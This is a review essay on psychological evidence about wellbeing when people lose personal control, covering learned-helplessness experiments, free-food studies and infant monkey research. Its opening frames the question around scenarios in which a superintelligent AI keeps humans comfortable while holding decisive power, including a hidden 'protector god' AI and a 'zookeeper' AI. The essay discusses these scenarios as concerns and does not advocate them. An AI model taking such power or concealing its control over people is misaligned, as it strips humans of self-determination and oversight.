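# Psychological evidence on wellbeing when personal control and autonomy are removed

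## What is lost when people lose control, and how wellbeing is measured

Personal control is a person's power to affect what happens to them. Psychologists have studied its loss in laboratories since the 1960s, and sociologists, physicians and economists have followed people who lost much of it in ordinary life: residents of nursing homes and asylums, prisoners, adults under guardianship, and workers whose factory closed. Much of this research bears on whether people would predictably be worse off in a life that is safe and well supplied but leaves them without power over their own affairs. No single study answers this question, partly because people who lose control usually lose other things too. Prisoners also lose company, privacy and good standing, and nursing home residents have usually lost health first. The question is also hard to answer because "control" covers several things, and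 a person can lose one and keep another. Measures of wellbeing differ as well, so a person can be worse off by one and no worse by another.

The question is timely because some AI researchers now discuss such a life as a good outcome for humanity. In the custodial AI scenario, an AI far more capable than people keeps them alive and comfortable but holds the decisive power. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that people in San Francisco's AI circles call a version of this scenario "handover", and that many there consider it one of the better futures available. The idea reached the general press in November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, rejected the view that the article linked to his company.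 *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his reply that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security.

*When Autonomy Breaks*, a 2025 paper on AI and human autonomy, claims that people who let an AI choose their dinner, job and vote would find that life had lost any coherent meaning. This is an empirical claim that public opinion cannot settle. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll of about 2,000 American adults in which 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. These answers show what people want now, but people may want control for reasons that have little to do with their own contentment, and they may misjudge how they would feel after ten years without it.

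### Kinds of control

Objective control is the real power of a person's actions to change what happens to them. Psychologists express it as a contingency, the difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome without the action)

For example, a care home resident may have a dial on her bedroom heater. If the room gets warm on 90% of the evenings when she turns the dial and on 20% of the evenings when she doesn't, the contingency is 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2). If a caretaker instead sets the heating for the whole building, and her room gets warm on 90% of evenings whatever she does, the room is warm as often as when she turned the dial, but the contingency is zero because she has no control over the heat.

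Control can fail at more than one point. Skinner (1996), in *A guide to constructs of control*, sorted more than 100 terms that psychologists had used for control and related concepts, and distinguished the agent, the means and the end. For example, a resident may be unable to turn a dial because of arthritis, which is a break between agent and means. Or she may turn it easily but get no result because the wire behind it is loose, which is a break between means and end that more strength would not fix.

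Thompson and Schlehofer, in *Perceived Control*, define personal control as the perception that one can get good outcomes or avoid bad ones through one's own actions. This perception need not be true. A resident who turns a disconnected heating dial every evening, and then feels the room grow warm, may be quite sure that she warmed it. Perceived and actual control also differ in some of the futures imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark, which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In one, a "protector god" AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. In another, a "zookeeper" AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. An all-powerful AI holds the final power in both futures. If wellbeing depends on perceived control alone, people living under the protector god should do well.

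Autonomy has a narrower meaning in psychology than in everyday speech. In self-determination theory, an account of human motivation and psychological needs, Martela and Ryan (2023) describe it in *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* as the feeling that one's behaviour is self-endorsed and willing. This differs from independence, which means managing without the help of others. A person can gladly rely heavily on other people, or manage alone only because everyone has abandoned them.

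All of these belong to individuals, whereas collective control is the power of a group to govern its own affairs. A group can lose it while each member still freely chooses what to eat and whom to visit. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe its complete loss as permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and cannot realistically regain it, though people may survive and even prosper. They add that delegation alone is not disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights, can replace whoever decides for them, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

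Independence, autonomy, objective control and perceived control can change separately. Suppose a woman with heart disease asks a cardiologist she has trusted for years to choose her drugs and doses. She is less independent because she no longer manages the illness by herself, but her autonomy has not fallen, because she endorses the arrangement and would make it again. She has little objective control over any particular prescription, yet she may have more control over her own survival, since calling the cardiologist does more for her heart than guessing at treatment herself would. Proxy control, one of the terms on Skinner's list, is the usual name for influence exercised through someone else. Her perceived control could rise or fall, since some patients in her position feel safer and more in charge, while others feel that their body now belongs to the clinic.

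The patient can also still refuse a drug or find another doctor. If the hospital withdrew that right without telling her, she would notice nothing on an ordinary day. Her perceived control and autonomy would not change, but she would have lost her objective control over the arrangement. Whether she and other citizens could then change the law on consent is a matter of collective control, which does not depend on her relationship with her cardiologist.

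### Measures of wellbeing

"Worse off" also needs to be defined. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets standards for official statistics, divides subjective wellbeing into affect, life evaluation and eudaimonia.

Affect is what a person feels at a given time, such as calm, worry or joy. The OECD advises survey designers to ask about the past 24 hours or less, because memory distorts reports over longer periods. It also advises them to ask about pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately, since a person can feel a lot of both in one day. Life evaluation is a judgement of one's life as a whole, typically on a scale from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). People make this judgement against a standard that can change, so someone who has stopped expecting much may give a 7 to a life they would once have rated 4.

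Eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for living well, is the least settled of the three. Martela and Ryan cite a count of at least 45 ways researchers have conceptualised it. They propose splitting it into meaning and functioning. Surveys often measure meaning by asking how far people feel that what they do is worthwhile. Functioning, for Martela and Ryan, centres on the needs for autonomy, competence and close relationships. To measure autonomy with a single question, they recommend asking people whether they are able to do things that they "really want and value in life". A person might answer no because others pressure them, or because they are poor or ill, so the question measures objective opportunity as well as willingness.

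*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of how people fare without paid employment, lists autonomy among the things that eudaimonic questionnaires measure, and the OECD's definition of eudaimonia includes feeling autonomous. If researchers take control away from people and then find lower scores on such a questionnaire, the drop partly reflects the loss of autonomy itself rather than its effect on wellbeing. Martela and Ryan reasonably answer that something counts as a psychological need only if, across cultures, satisfying it makes people feel and function better and blocking it makes them feel worse. But that test works only if researchers measure autonomy separately from the outcome, so feelings, symptoms and survival are better evidence on this question than a broad eudaimonia score.

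Clinical symptoms are more persistent than low mood. Nearly everyone feels sad or worried at times, so screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety usually measure whether these feelings were frequent or intense over the whole of the past two or four weeks. Initiative concerns behaviour, specifically whether people start activities, seek company, or try to get out of an unpleasant situation when they could. It is missing from Chan and colleagues' dimensions of wellbeing, but it matters a great deal in research on confinement because a person who has given up may report little distress. Physical illness, performance on memory tests and death do not depend on self-reported feelings, but they have many causes besides control.

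Most aspects of wellbeing are harder to measure in institutions. The large national surveys sample households, which leaves out most people in prisons and nursing homes. The OECD considers it inappropriate for one person to report another's subjective wellbeing, but some nursing home research relies on nurses' ratings of residents who are too frail to answer. The OECD also stresses privacy for sensitive questions, and residents have reasons to sound content when staff they depend on can hear their answers.

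Different measures of wellbeing often give conflicting results. According to Chan and colleagues, some research finds that unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs but feel about as good from day to day, apparently because they swap unenjoyable work for leisure. More than 90% of retirees in large American panel studies are satisfied with their lives, but retirement causes some decline in cognitive ability. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed, so their satisfaction scores must have reflected something like social standing. Martela and Ryan add that a sense of purpose predicts longevity better than life satisfaction does. These findings are about groups, but the measures can also conflict within one person. A well-cared-for resident could have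 pleasant days and call herself satisfied while she starts fewer activities each month and her memory fades.

### Kinds of evidence

In a laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assign subjects to conditions and control what happens to them. They can expose two subjects to identical events and let only one of them influence the events, which separates the loss of control from the unpleasantness of the events more cleanly than any other method. However, the events are brief and artificial, and the subjects are often animals. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to twenty years of comfortable custody, so experiments cannot directly test the effects of losing control for that long.

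A field experiment uses random assignment in everyday settings. Chan and colleagues point to trials that randomly assigned people to do volunteer work or to join a youth employment programme. Such trials can show that a change made a difference in a real setting, though usually over months rather than decades. Participants and staff may also behave differently because they know about the study. It also matters whether the researchers randomised individuals or whole groups. If they gave one nursing home ward more choice and left another unchanged, a good nurse on one ward could produce the whole result, however many residents lived there.

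Natural experiments use events that happen to people for reasons unrelated to their own condition, such as a lottery win or the closure of a whole factory. Closures are useful because everyone loses their job, whereas in other layoffs sick workers are more likely to lose theirs than healthy ones. In a Danish study of closures that Chan and colleagues describe, mortality was 79% higher in the year of the job loss and still 11% higher twenty years later. If 5 workers in 1,000 would have died that year anyway, a 79% increase means about 9 deaths. This is good evidence that losing a job can kill, but much weaker evidence about control, because the workers also lost their wages, colleagues, status and routine.

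Correlational studies compare people as they are. A survey at one point in time is the weakest kind, and a study that follows the same people for years is better because it shows what changed first. Chan and colleagues use correlational evidence to support one of their main conclusions, that choice matters. Between 20% and 30% of retirees regard their retirement as forced, and these people report worse physical and mental health than those who retired by choice, even after researchers adjust for health, income and life events. The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison isn't enough to establish it. Bad health and layoffs are among the things that force people to retire, and researchers can adjust only for what they measured, and only as accurately as they measured it. Unhappy people may also be more likely to describe their retirement as forced. A meta-analysis, which pools many studies,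 gives a more precise estimate but doesn't remove a bias that all the studies share.

### Reading a correlation and a confidence interval

Correlational results are usually reported as a number called r, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. If perceived control and life satisfaction correlate at r = 0.3, a middling value for psychology, people one standard deviation above average in perceived control will be, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average in satisfaction. That is 0.6 of a point if the standard deviation of satisfaction is 2 points on the 0-to-10 scale. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, here 9%. A correlation of this size is a real tendency across a population but a poor guide to any one person. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people with above-average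 control will also have above-average satisfaction, compared with 40 of every 100 with below-average control.

The correlation may arise because control makes people satisfied, because satisfied people feel more in control, or because good health produces both. A cheerful mood can also create part of the correlation by raising both scores when the same person fills in both questionnaires on the same afternoon.

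A confidence interval shows how much a figure might be affected by chance in who was sampled. With 100 participants, an r of 0.3 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.47. With 2,000, the OECD's minimum for a national wellbeing survey, the interval narrows to about 0.26 to 0.34. With 20, it runs from −0.16 to 0.66, so the data are compatible with either no relation or a strong one. If researchers drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. A survey of 2,000 people that didn't ask about their health would still produce a narrow interval, but the correlation may reflect illness more than control.

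## Uncontrollable harm: learned helplessness and its revision

In the 1960s, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs equal electric shocks that only some of the dogs could stop. Their results became the best-known evidence that losing control is harmful in itself. Two of the psychologists, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, later concluded that they had explained the results backwards. Unlike their new explanation, the old one suggested that animals without control could become passive even if nothing hurt them.

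### The experiments with dogs

Learned helplessness was discovered by accident. Two graduate students, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, had been teaching dogs to associate a tone with a shock. They later put the dogs in a shuttlebox, a cage with two compartments, where a dog can end a shock by jumping over the barrier between them. Dogs usually learn this easily, but most of these never did.

In *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, Overmier and Seligman (1967) dropped the tone and studied the shocks alone. They strapped dogs into a hammock and gave them 64 five-second shocks through electrodes on the hind feet. Nothing the dogs did affected the shocks. A day later, each dog had ten trials in the shuttlebox. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later the floor delivered a shock that lasted until the dog jumped the barrier or the trial ended. Five of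 the eight previously shocked dogs never escaped, compared with one of eight dogs that had received no earlier shocks. The previously shocked dogs at first yelped and ran about like the others, but they soon went quiet and waited for the shock to end. Some crossed the barrier between trials, so they were strong enough to jump.

Overmier and Seligman tested whether the dogs failed to escape because they had learned to tense their muscles in the hammock, which eased the pain but later interfered with jumping. They paralysed some dogs with curare, a drug that blocks the muscles, while giving the shocks. These dogs also had trouble escaping a day later, whereas dogs that received curare without shocks did not. Stronger shocks in the shuttlebox did not get previously shocked dogs moving, which suggests that they had not just got used to the pain.

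These comparisons were between shock and no shock, so they could not isolate the effect of control. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, isolated it using three groups of eight dogs. The escape group could stop each of 64 shocks by pressing a panel with their heads. The yoked group had the same panels, but pressing them did nothing. The researchers set the length of each yoked shock to the escape group's average on the same trial, so both groups received the same amount of shock on average. The third group received no shocks at this stage. All the dogs went into the shuttlebox a day later.

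| Group | Earlier shocks | Average failures to escape in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Could stop them | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | Could not stop them | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | None | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Dogs that had been able to stop the shocks did about as well as dogs that had received none, so the pain alone did not make the yoked dogs passive. The groups were small, and Seligman and Maier had dropped two dogs from the escape group because they never learned to use the panel, which could have made that group look more capable than it was. One of the two later escaped normally in the shuttlebox, and the other was too ill to test. The basic effect also appeared across about 150 dogs given inescapable shocks, which Maier and Seligman (1976) reviewed in *Learned Helplessness*. Two thirds failed to learn to escape and the rest seemed completely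 normal, while only about 5% of untreated dogs failed.

The review also describes a famous 1958 experiment that suggested having control was harmful. Four "executive" monkeys that could prevent shocks by pressing a bar developed stomach ulcers and died, but their four yoked partners did not. However, the researchers had given the executive role to the first four monkeys to start pressing instead of assigning it at random, and these may have been the most emotional animals. When the psychologist Jay Weiss repeated the design with rats and assigned them at random, the rats with control had fewer and milder ulcers than the yoked rats.

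### The original theory

Maier and Seligman called the dogs' condition learned helplessness and defined control by the contingency between an action and an outcome. For example, a dog in the escape group would have control if the shock ended within three seconds on 90% of trials when it pressed the panel, but on only 10% when it didn't. A yoked dog would have no control if the shock ended that soon on 60% of trials whether it pressed or not.

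with control: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

without control: 0.6 − 0.6 = 0

The yoked dog still gets quick relief after most of its presses. It can discover that the panel is useless only if it also keeps track of what happens when it does not press. Many psychologists at the time thought animals learned only from the pairing of an action with a reward, so it was bold to claim that dogs compare the probability of relief with and without pressing. An animal also has control when the contingency is negative, because it can get relief by not responding. It lacks control over an outcome only when the contingency is zero for everything it can do.

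According to the original theory, the yoked dogs learned that nothing they did affected the shock, and they expected the same in the shuttlebox. This expectation gave them less reason to try and made success harder to recognise. The difficulty in recognising success would explain why some dogs jumped the barrier once, ended the shock, and then went back to enduring it. The theory also fitted the results of a treatment in which researchers dragged three helpless dogs back and forth across the shuttlebox on leashes, so that each crossing ended the shock. The dogs began to move by themselves after 20, 35 and 50 crossings.

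This reasoning does not require the uncontrollable event to be painful, so Maier and Seligman expected that animals given food regardless of what they did would later be slower to learn how to get it. A separate line of experiments has tested this prediction.

The theory did not easily explain why the effect faded. When Overmier and Seligman waited two days or longer before the shuttlebox test, the dogs escaped about as well as dogs that had never been shocked. If the dogs had learned that they were powerless, it is odd that they forgot it so quickly. The effect did not always fade, however. Five of the six most helpless dogs in Seligman and Maier's yoked group still failed on every trial a week later, though by then they had also had a day of failure in the shuttlebox. Repeated sessions of inescapable shock also had effects that lasted at least a week. But *From helplessness to controllability*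 (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reports that the effects of a single session usually last two or three days.

The theory also left several effects of inescapable shock unexplained. Animals that had received inescapable shocks fought less, ate and drank less, slept badly, kept away from other animals and learned new fears more strongly. Animals that had received equal but escapable shocks showed none of these changes. A belief that jumping is useless might keep a dog from jumping, but would not obviously disturb its sleep.

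*Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype*, a study of rats, cites evidence that unpredictability, rather than lack of control, may cause the harm. The yoked animal receives the same shocks as the animal that can end them, but only the animal with control knows when a shock is about to end.

### The first experiments with people

Hiroto (1974) repeated the design with college students and loud noise. One group could turn the noise off by pressing a button, a yoked group could not, and a third group heard no noise. The students then had to escape noise by moving a hand from one side of a box to the other. Most of the yoked group sat through this noise without escaping it. Students also did worse if Hiroto had told them that the task depended on chance, or if they had said on a questionnaire that luck determined what happened in their lives.

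The effect carried over from one kind of task to another. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that students who had worked on unsolvable problems later failed to escape noise, and that students who had sat through inescapable noise later failed at anagrams. In a related experiment, all the anagrams were scrambled in the same order. Students who had heard inescapable noise needed about seven correct answers in a row before they noticed the pattern, while the others needed about four.

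Maier and Seligman's 1976 review also describes experiments by David Glass and Jerome Singer in which students listened to an unpleasant mix of office machines and foreign speech. One group had a button that they believed would stop the noise, but the experimenters asked them to avoid using it. Nobody pressed it, and these students did as well on later tasks as students who had really controlled the noise. A false belief in control may therefore protect people as well as real control does, at least during an hour-long laboratory session.

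People also ask why they failed, and their answers differ. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned helplessness in humans*, revised the theory to allow for this. The revised version sorts causes by whether they are internal or external, stable or temporary, and global or specific (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025, *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*). A student who fails an exam may conclude that she is stupid, an internal and stable cause that affects most of her life. Or she may blame one badly written exam, which gives her no reason to expect failure elsewhere. The revision explains why the same uncontrollable event can discourage one person for months and another for an afternoon. It also means that an experimenter who takes control away from people doesn't determine what they learn from it.

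### The reversal

In 2016 Maier and Seligman withdrew their theory's central claim that animals learn to be helpless. *Learned helplessness at fifty* (Maier and Seligman, 2016) concludes that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged harm, and that animals instead learn that they have control. Maier and Seligman still held that control explained the difference between the groups, but now thought the important learning occurred in the group that had it.

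The 1967 results fit both versions of the theory. The yoked dogs would be passive and the others would not if shock were harmless until an animal learned that it had no control, but also if prolonged shock made any animal passive unless it detected that it had control. Baratta and colleagues explain that researchers in 1967 knew of hardly any other effects of shock on later behaviour, so Seligman and Maier asked only what had gone wrong with the yoked group and did not think to ask why the escape group was unharmed.

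Researchers used evidence from rats' brains to decide between the two versions of the theory. In the modern experiment, two rats sit in separate small boxes, each with electrodes on its tail and a wheel in front of it. One rat can end each shock by turning its wheel. Its yoked partner receives shocks that start and stop at the same moments, but its wheel has no effect. A third rat receives no shocks.

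The passivity depends on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the rat's brainstem, roughly a third of which release serotonin. Shock excites these serotonin neurons through several other stress-sensitive regions, equally whether or not the rat can stop the shock. The neurons then release serotonin in the amygdala, where it increases fear, and in part of the midbrain, where it inhibits escape. Destroying the nucleus or blocking its serotonin neurons prevents the later passivity, and activating those neurons with a drug produces it without any shock.

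When a rat can stop the shock, a second process limits the activity of the serotonin neurons. Regions that track the results of actions, including part of the medial prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, detect that turning the wheel stops the shock. Neurons from this part of the cortex then excite inhibitory cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, which inhibit the serotonin neurons.

If this account is right, control should stop protecting rats when the prefrontal cortex is silenced. Baratta and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a drug to silence the region temporarily during the shocks. Rats with a working wheel learned to turn it as quickly as usual, but their serotonin neurons responded as strongly as those of the yoked rats, and they later froze and failed to escape. The drug made no difference to the yoked rats. In a second experiment, researchers activated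 the region, and yoked rats escaped well in the later test even though they had not been able to control the shocks.

In these experiments, objective control was neither sufficient nor necessary to protect rats. Rats with a silenced cortex were not protected even though they had complete control over the length of each shock, while yoked rats with an activated cortex were protected without any control. Rats can't report whether they feel in control, but the results fit those of Glass and Singer's students, who benefited from a button they never used because they believed it would work.

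The new account also addresses two problems with the old one: how long the effects last and how many behaviours they involve. Intense activity desensitises the receptors that normally restrain the serotonin neurons, and the receptors take a few days to recover, which fits the two or three days that the effects last. During that time, even five minutes with an unfamiliar young rat causes a large release of serotonin. Because the neurons reach many parts of the brain, they can change fear, social behaviour and escape at once.

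### Protection from earlier control

Seligman and Maier found in 1967 that earlier control over shock could protect dogs from the effects of inescapable shock, which psychologists call immunization. They gave nine dogs ten trials of escapable shock in the shuttlebox, then inescapable shocks in the harness the next day. Back in the shuttlebox, these dogs escaped about as well as dogs that had been in the harness without shocks. They had also pressed the useless panels in the harness more often than inexperienced dogs did. Another nine dogs, whose first shuttlebox shocks ended regardless of what they did, were not protected.

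Amat, Paul and colleagues (2006), in *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress*, traced the protective effect of earlier control to the same circuit. They let male rats stop shocks by turning a wheel, and a week later gave them inescapable shocks in a different apparatus. The earlier experience reduced serotonin release during the second session to about the level that escapable shock normally produces. Silencing the prefrontal cortex during either session removed the protection against later passivity. A drug that blocks the production of new proteins, which lasting changes in the brain require, removed it only when given around the first session. The prefrontal cortex therefore seems to store something when the rat first has control and to use it when control is gone.

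This protection extends to other kinds of stress. According to Baratta and colleagues, control over shock also protected rats against the effects of defeat by another rat a week later, even though the defeat took place on a different floor of the building with different experimenters. Adolescent rats that had controlled shocks at 35 days old were still protected as adults, 56 days later. In another experiment, rats competed for the only warm spot on a cold floor. Rats that had controlled shocks a week earlier won it more often than rats that had never been shocked, so control had done more than cancel the harm.

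Immunization required adversity but did not strictly require control. When researchers activated the prefrontal cortex of rats during inescapable shock, the rats were protected against the effects of later inescapable shock, even though they had never had control. Activating it without shock gave no protection. Baratta and colleagues infer that a person who experiences only good events may never develop this kind of resilience. This is speculation from rats, but it is relevant to people whose difficulties have all been removed by someone else.

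### Limits of the evidence

Control doesn't prevent all the effects of shock. Baratta and colleagues list several that are the same with and without it. Stress hormones rise as high and for as long, and changes in heart rate, other automatic functions and many immune responses don't differ. Rats with and without control run less on their exercise wheels and lose some of their preference for sugar water, which researchers often treat as a sign that an animal enjoys things less. Control does prevent the effects that depend on particular brain circuits, chiefly passivity and exaggerated fear.

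A larger limit is that most of this research used male rats. Female rats learn to turn the wheel just as well, but in the standard task this control does not protect them. They later show as much fear, social avoidance and failure to escape as yoked females. The reason appears to be that they turn the wheel out of habit, and the protective circuit is engaged only by a separate brain system for actions chosen for their results. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, the females relied less on habit and control began to protect them. Females evidently have the circuit, but the standard task does not engage it. Baratta and colleagues say that nobody knows whether anything similar is true of women.

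The claim that control does not affect stress hormones may also need to be narrowed to account for research on females. *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns*, a more recent study, reports that coping affects patterns of corticosterone, the rat's main stress hormone, in the bodies and brains of female rats.

The evidence from people is thinner, and some of it contradicts the early experiments. Meine, Schüler and colleagues (2020), in *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans*, tried to build a close human version of the yoked design. In their first study, people who could stop the unpleasant stimulus felt more in control than their yoked partners, but the two groups did not differ in how well they later escaped. The team then tested 98 people on a changed task, in which participants had to work out how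 to stop the stimulus. This time the yoked group felt more helpless, but mood worsened equally in both groups. The yoked participants also became more active in the later escape test, where the theory predicts passivity. Much of their activity was wasted, and they became less efficient as the test went on. Perhaps people respond to a short loss of control by trying harder, and give up only after a much longer one.

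Brain scans offer some support for the circuit in humans. Kerr, McLaren and colleagues (2012), in *Controllability Modulates the Anticipatory Response in the Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned 21 people with snake phobia. On some trials they could avoid a snake video by pressing a button fast enough, and on others their speed made no difference. A region of the prefrontal cortex similar to the one in the rat studies was more active while they waited on the trials they could influence. But the scans did not show that this activity protects people. The participants' control was also limited, because the software adjusted the deadline so that they avoided only about half the videos.

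*Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition*, a recent review, describes an experiment that tested people's attention before and after stress. Moderate, controllable stress improved their performance, while uncontrollable or extreme stress made it worse. *Perceived control as a resilience factor* summarises studies in which people who felt more control over bad events were less depressed, had a smaller hormonal response to social stress and lived longer. These findings are only correlational. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso hypothesise that therapists could build people's resilience by teaching them to notice when their actions work.

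### A life without control or harm

All of these experiments vary control over something painful. They compare a bad situation that an animal can change with an equally bad one that it can't. The animals in the third group, which receive no shocks, live in laboratory cages, eat what the staff provide and decide very little. Yet they do well by the measures in these experiments because nobody has shocked them. Nine of Seligman and Maier's dogs spent 90 minutes strapped into the harness without shocks and escaped normally the next day. This is weak evidence about long confinement, since 90 minutes is short and these dogs had controlled shocks in the shuttlebox the day before. But the revised theory would predict the same result. If passivity is a reaction to prolonged harm, and control works by suppressing that reaction, then a lack of control should not cause passivity when there is no harm.

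Learned helplessness is therefore poor evidence that a comfortable life without control would make people passive or depressed. It is also not evidence that such a life would be harmless, because the experiments lasted only days or weeks and did not compare caged animals with animals that ran their own lives.

The findings apply more directly if some harm remains, as it does in any life that includes illness, pain or bereavement. A yoked rat's shock ends at the same instant as its partner's, yet the yoked rat is still worse off, at least if it is male. Care that ends suffering promptly might therefore leave people more fearful and passive than if they could have ended it themselves, and less prepared for suffering when it comes. Maier and Seligman's 1976 review reports that dogs raised from birth in laboratory cages, with little experience of controlling anything, became lastingly helpless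 after small amounts of inescapable shock. Those dogs had also missed much else, including ordinary company and exercise, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that the harm from a sheltered life could go unnoticed for years, until something goes wrong.

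## Being provided for without having to act

The original theory of learned helplessness predicted that uncontrollable food, like uncontrollable shock, would make animals slower to learn. Psychologists tested this prediction in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly on hungry pigeons and rats, and their results conflict.

### Free food in the laboratory

The supposed effect of being provided for without having to act became known as learned laziness. In an early experiment that Maier and Seligman describe in their 1976 review, one group of pigeons got grain by pressing a treadle, a second got grain without doing anything, and a third had only brief practice at eating from the feeder. All the birds then went into a box where a key lit up shortly before each delivery of grain. Pigeons normally start to peck such a key. The birds that had pressed the treadle started pecking soonest, and those that had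 been given grain without doing anything started last.

Critics pointed out that grain arrived in this test whether or not a bird pecked, so birds that were slow to peck lost no food. The free-food group might also have learned to stand beside the feeder because grain came by itself, which would have kept them away from the key. A follow-up experiment addressed some of these objections and still found that free grain slowed learning, especially when birds had to press a treadle three times for each delivery. But *Effects Of Treadle Training On Autoshaped Keypecking* (1974) reports that earlier free food had minimal effect on how pigeons learned to peck. Maier and Seligman themselves warned that many of these results had other possible explanations.

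Goodkin's 1976 experiment supports the theory more directly, because it moved from a pleasant event to a painful one. Rosellini (1978) reports in *Inescapable shock interferes with the acquisition of an appetitive operant* that Goodkin's rats received food regardless of what they did and were later slower to learn to escape or avoid shock. Food and shock have little in common, so the rats may have learned that acting is generally useless. However, Rosellini and DeCola (1981) note in *Inescapable shock interferes with the acquisition of a low-activity response* that such findings also fit simpler explanations, such as the animals having got into the habit of keeping still.

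The effect also carries over from shock to food, but weakly. Rosellini's rats were slow to press a lever for food after inescapable shock, but caught up by the sixth press. Rosellini suggests that each press that brought food may have undone some of the earlier learning.

Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in an appetitive discrete-trial T-maze discrimination test*, used more comparison groups than most researchers, dividing 40 hungry rats into four groups. Over seven sessions, one group earned 980 food pellets by pressing a bar. A yoked group received the same pellets at the same times, but pressing its bar did nothing. A third group found each session's pellets already in the cup, and a fourth stayed in its home cages and got an equal amount of ordinary food. Two days later, Job began training all the rats to alternate between left and right turns in a T-shaped maze, without knowing each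 rat's group.

| Group | How the food arrived | Average trials needed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Earning | One pellet per press | 41.2 |
| Home cage | Extra ordinary food | 52.9 |
| All at once | Waiting in the cup | 58.6 |
| Yoked | When the partner pressed | 65.2 |

The yoked rats learned more slowly than the rats that had earned their food. Since both groups got the same pellets at the same times, the difference must come from control. But this comparison cannot show whether free food slowed learning or earning food improved it. The yoked rats also learned more slowly than the home-cage rats, which had experienced neither, and this suggests that free food did some harm. But the home-cage rats had never seen the box or the pellets, and familiarity with either could have affected later learning.

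The all-at-once group rules out this last possibility, because those rats were already familiar with both the box and the pellets. The yoked rats were not reliably slower than this group, so the evidence of harm is weak. Job answers that the all-at-once rats had also received food they could not control, which may have slowed them a little. That is possible, but a person with a full larder is more like the all-at-once rats than the yoked rats, whose food arrived at times they could not choose.

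All four groups ran through the maze equally fast, so free food had not made the yoked rats lazy. It had only made them slower to learn which turn led to food. This may explain a result that seemed to contradict the theory. In an experiment that Job discusses, rats that had received free food later ran down a straight alley for more. They were no slower than other rats at three of the four stages of testing, and faster at the other. A straight alley leaves little to learn, so it would not reveal a learning problem. Beatty and Maki also looked for learned laziness in rats in 1979 and did not find it, and Job lists their experiment among those in which free food helped.

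The animals in these experiments were hungry, so the experiments did not test comfort. Job's rats had lost about a fifth of their weight before they earned or received any pellets. Food relieved an unpleasant state, much as the end of a shock does, so the yoked rats lacked control over a harm as well as over a pleasure.

Experiments with people don't involve hunger, but they have other problems. Hejka (1994), in *The Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Task Complexity on Learned Helplessness*, describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants they were right whatever they answered. These participants later did worse at anagrams than people who had solved real problems, but only on one of three measures. Other researchers have found clearer deficits after unearned success. Hejka doubts that lack of control explains these deficits, since unearned rewards can also frustrate people,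 and praise soon sounds ridiculous when it has nothing to do with what they did. People who frequently succeed also tend to believe they caused their success. People who are generously provided for could therefore believe they have a lot of control when they have none.

### Infant monkeys with control over treats

In *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) studied control over pleasant events for months rather than hours. They raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four, starting in the second month of life. Two groups had devices they could operate to get food, water and treats. Two yoked groups had identical devices that did nothing. They received the same things whenever a monkey in one of the first two groups operated a working device. The fifth group grew up in a standard laboratory cage without the devices or the variety of treats.

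Tests began in the second half of the monkeys' first year. The monkeys with control showed less fear of a mechanical toy robot and explored an unfamiliar playroom more than the yoked monkeys did. When the researchers separated monkeys from their companions, the monkeys with control coped better only if they could do something about the situation. On most measures the yoked monkeys did not differ from those in the standard cage. Mineka and colleagues concluded that control had helped the two groups that had it, not that free treats had harmed the yoked monkeys.

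The conclusion is reasonable, but the monkeys in the standard cage also depended on staff for everything. The comparison therefore shows only that extra treats did no harm to monkeys that already had little control. By these measures, the treats did them little good either. Monkeys that live together also influence one another, so with only two groups in each condition, one bold animal could have affected the results. A later study of 12 infant monkeys, *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses* (Roma, Champoux and Suomi, 2006), found that control over treats made no difference to baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol. If control makes young monkeys bolder, it does not seem to do so by lowering their everyday stress.

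### Animals that work anyway, and animals in zoos

Many animals will work for food even when the same food is freely available, a behavior psychologists call contrafreeloading. A rat, for example, may press a lever for pellets when a full dish of identical ones is beside it. But Hothersall, Huey and Thatcher (1973), in *The preference of rats for free or response-produced food*, found that most of their rats preferred the free food, which is evidence against a general need to work for food.

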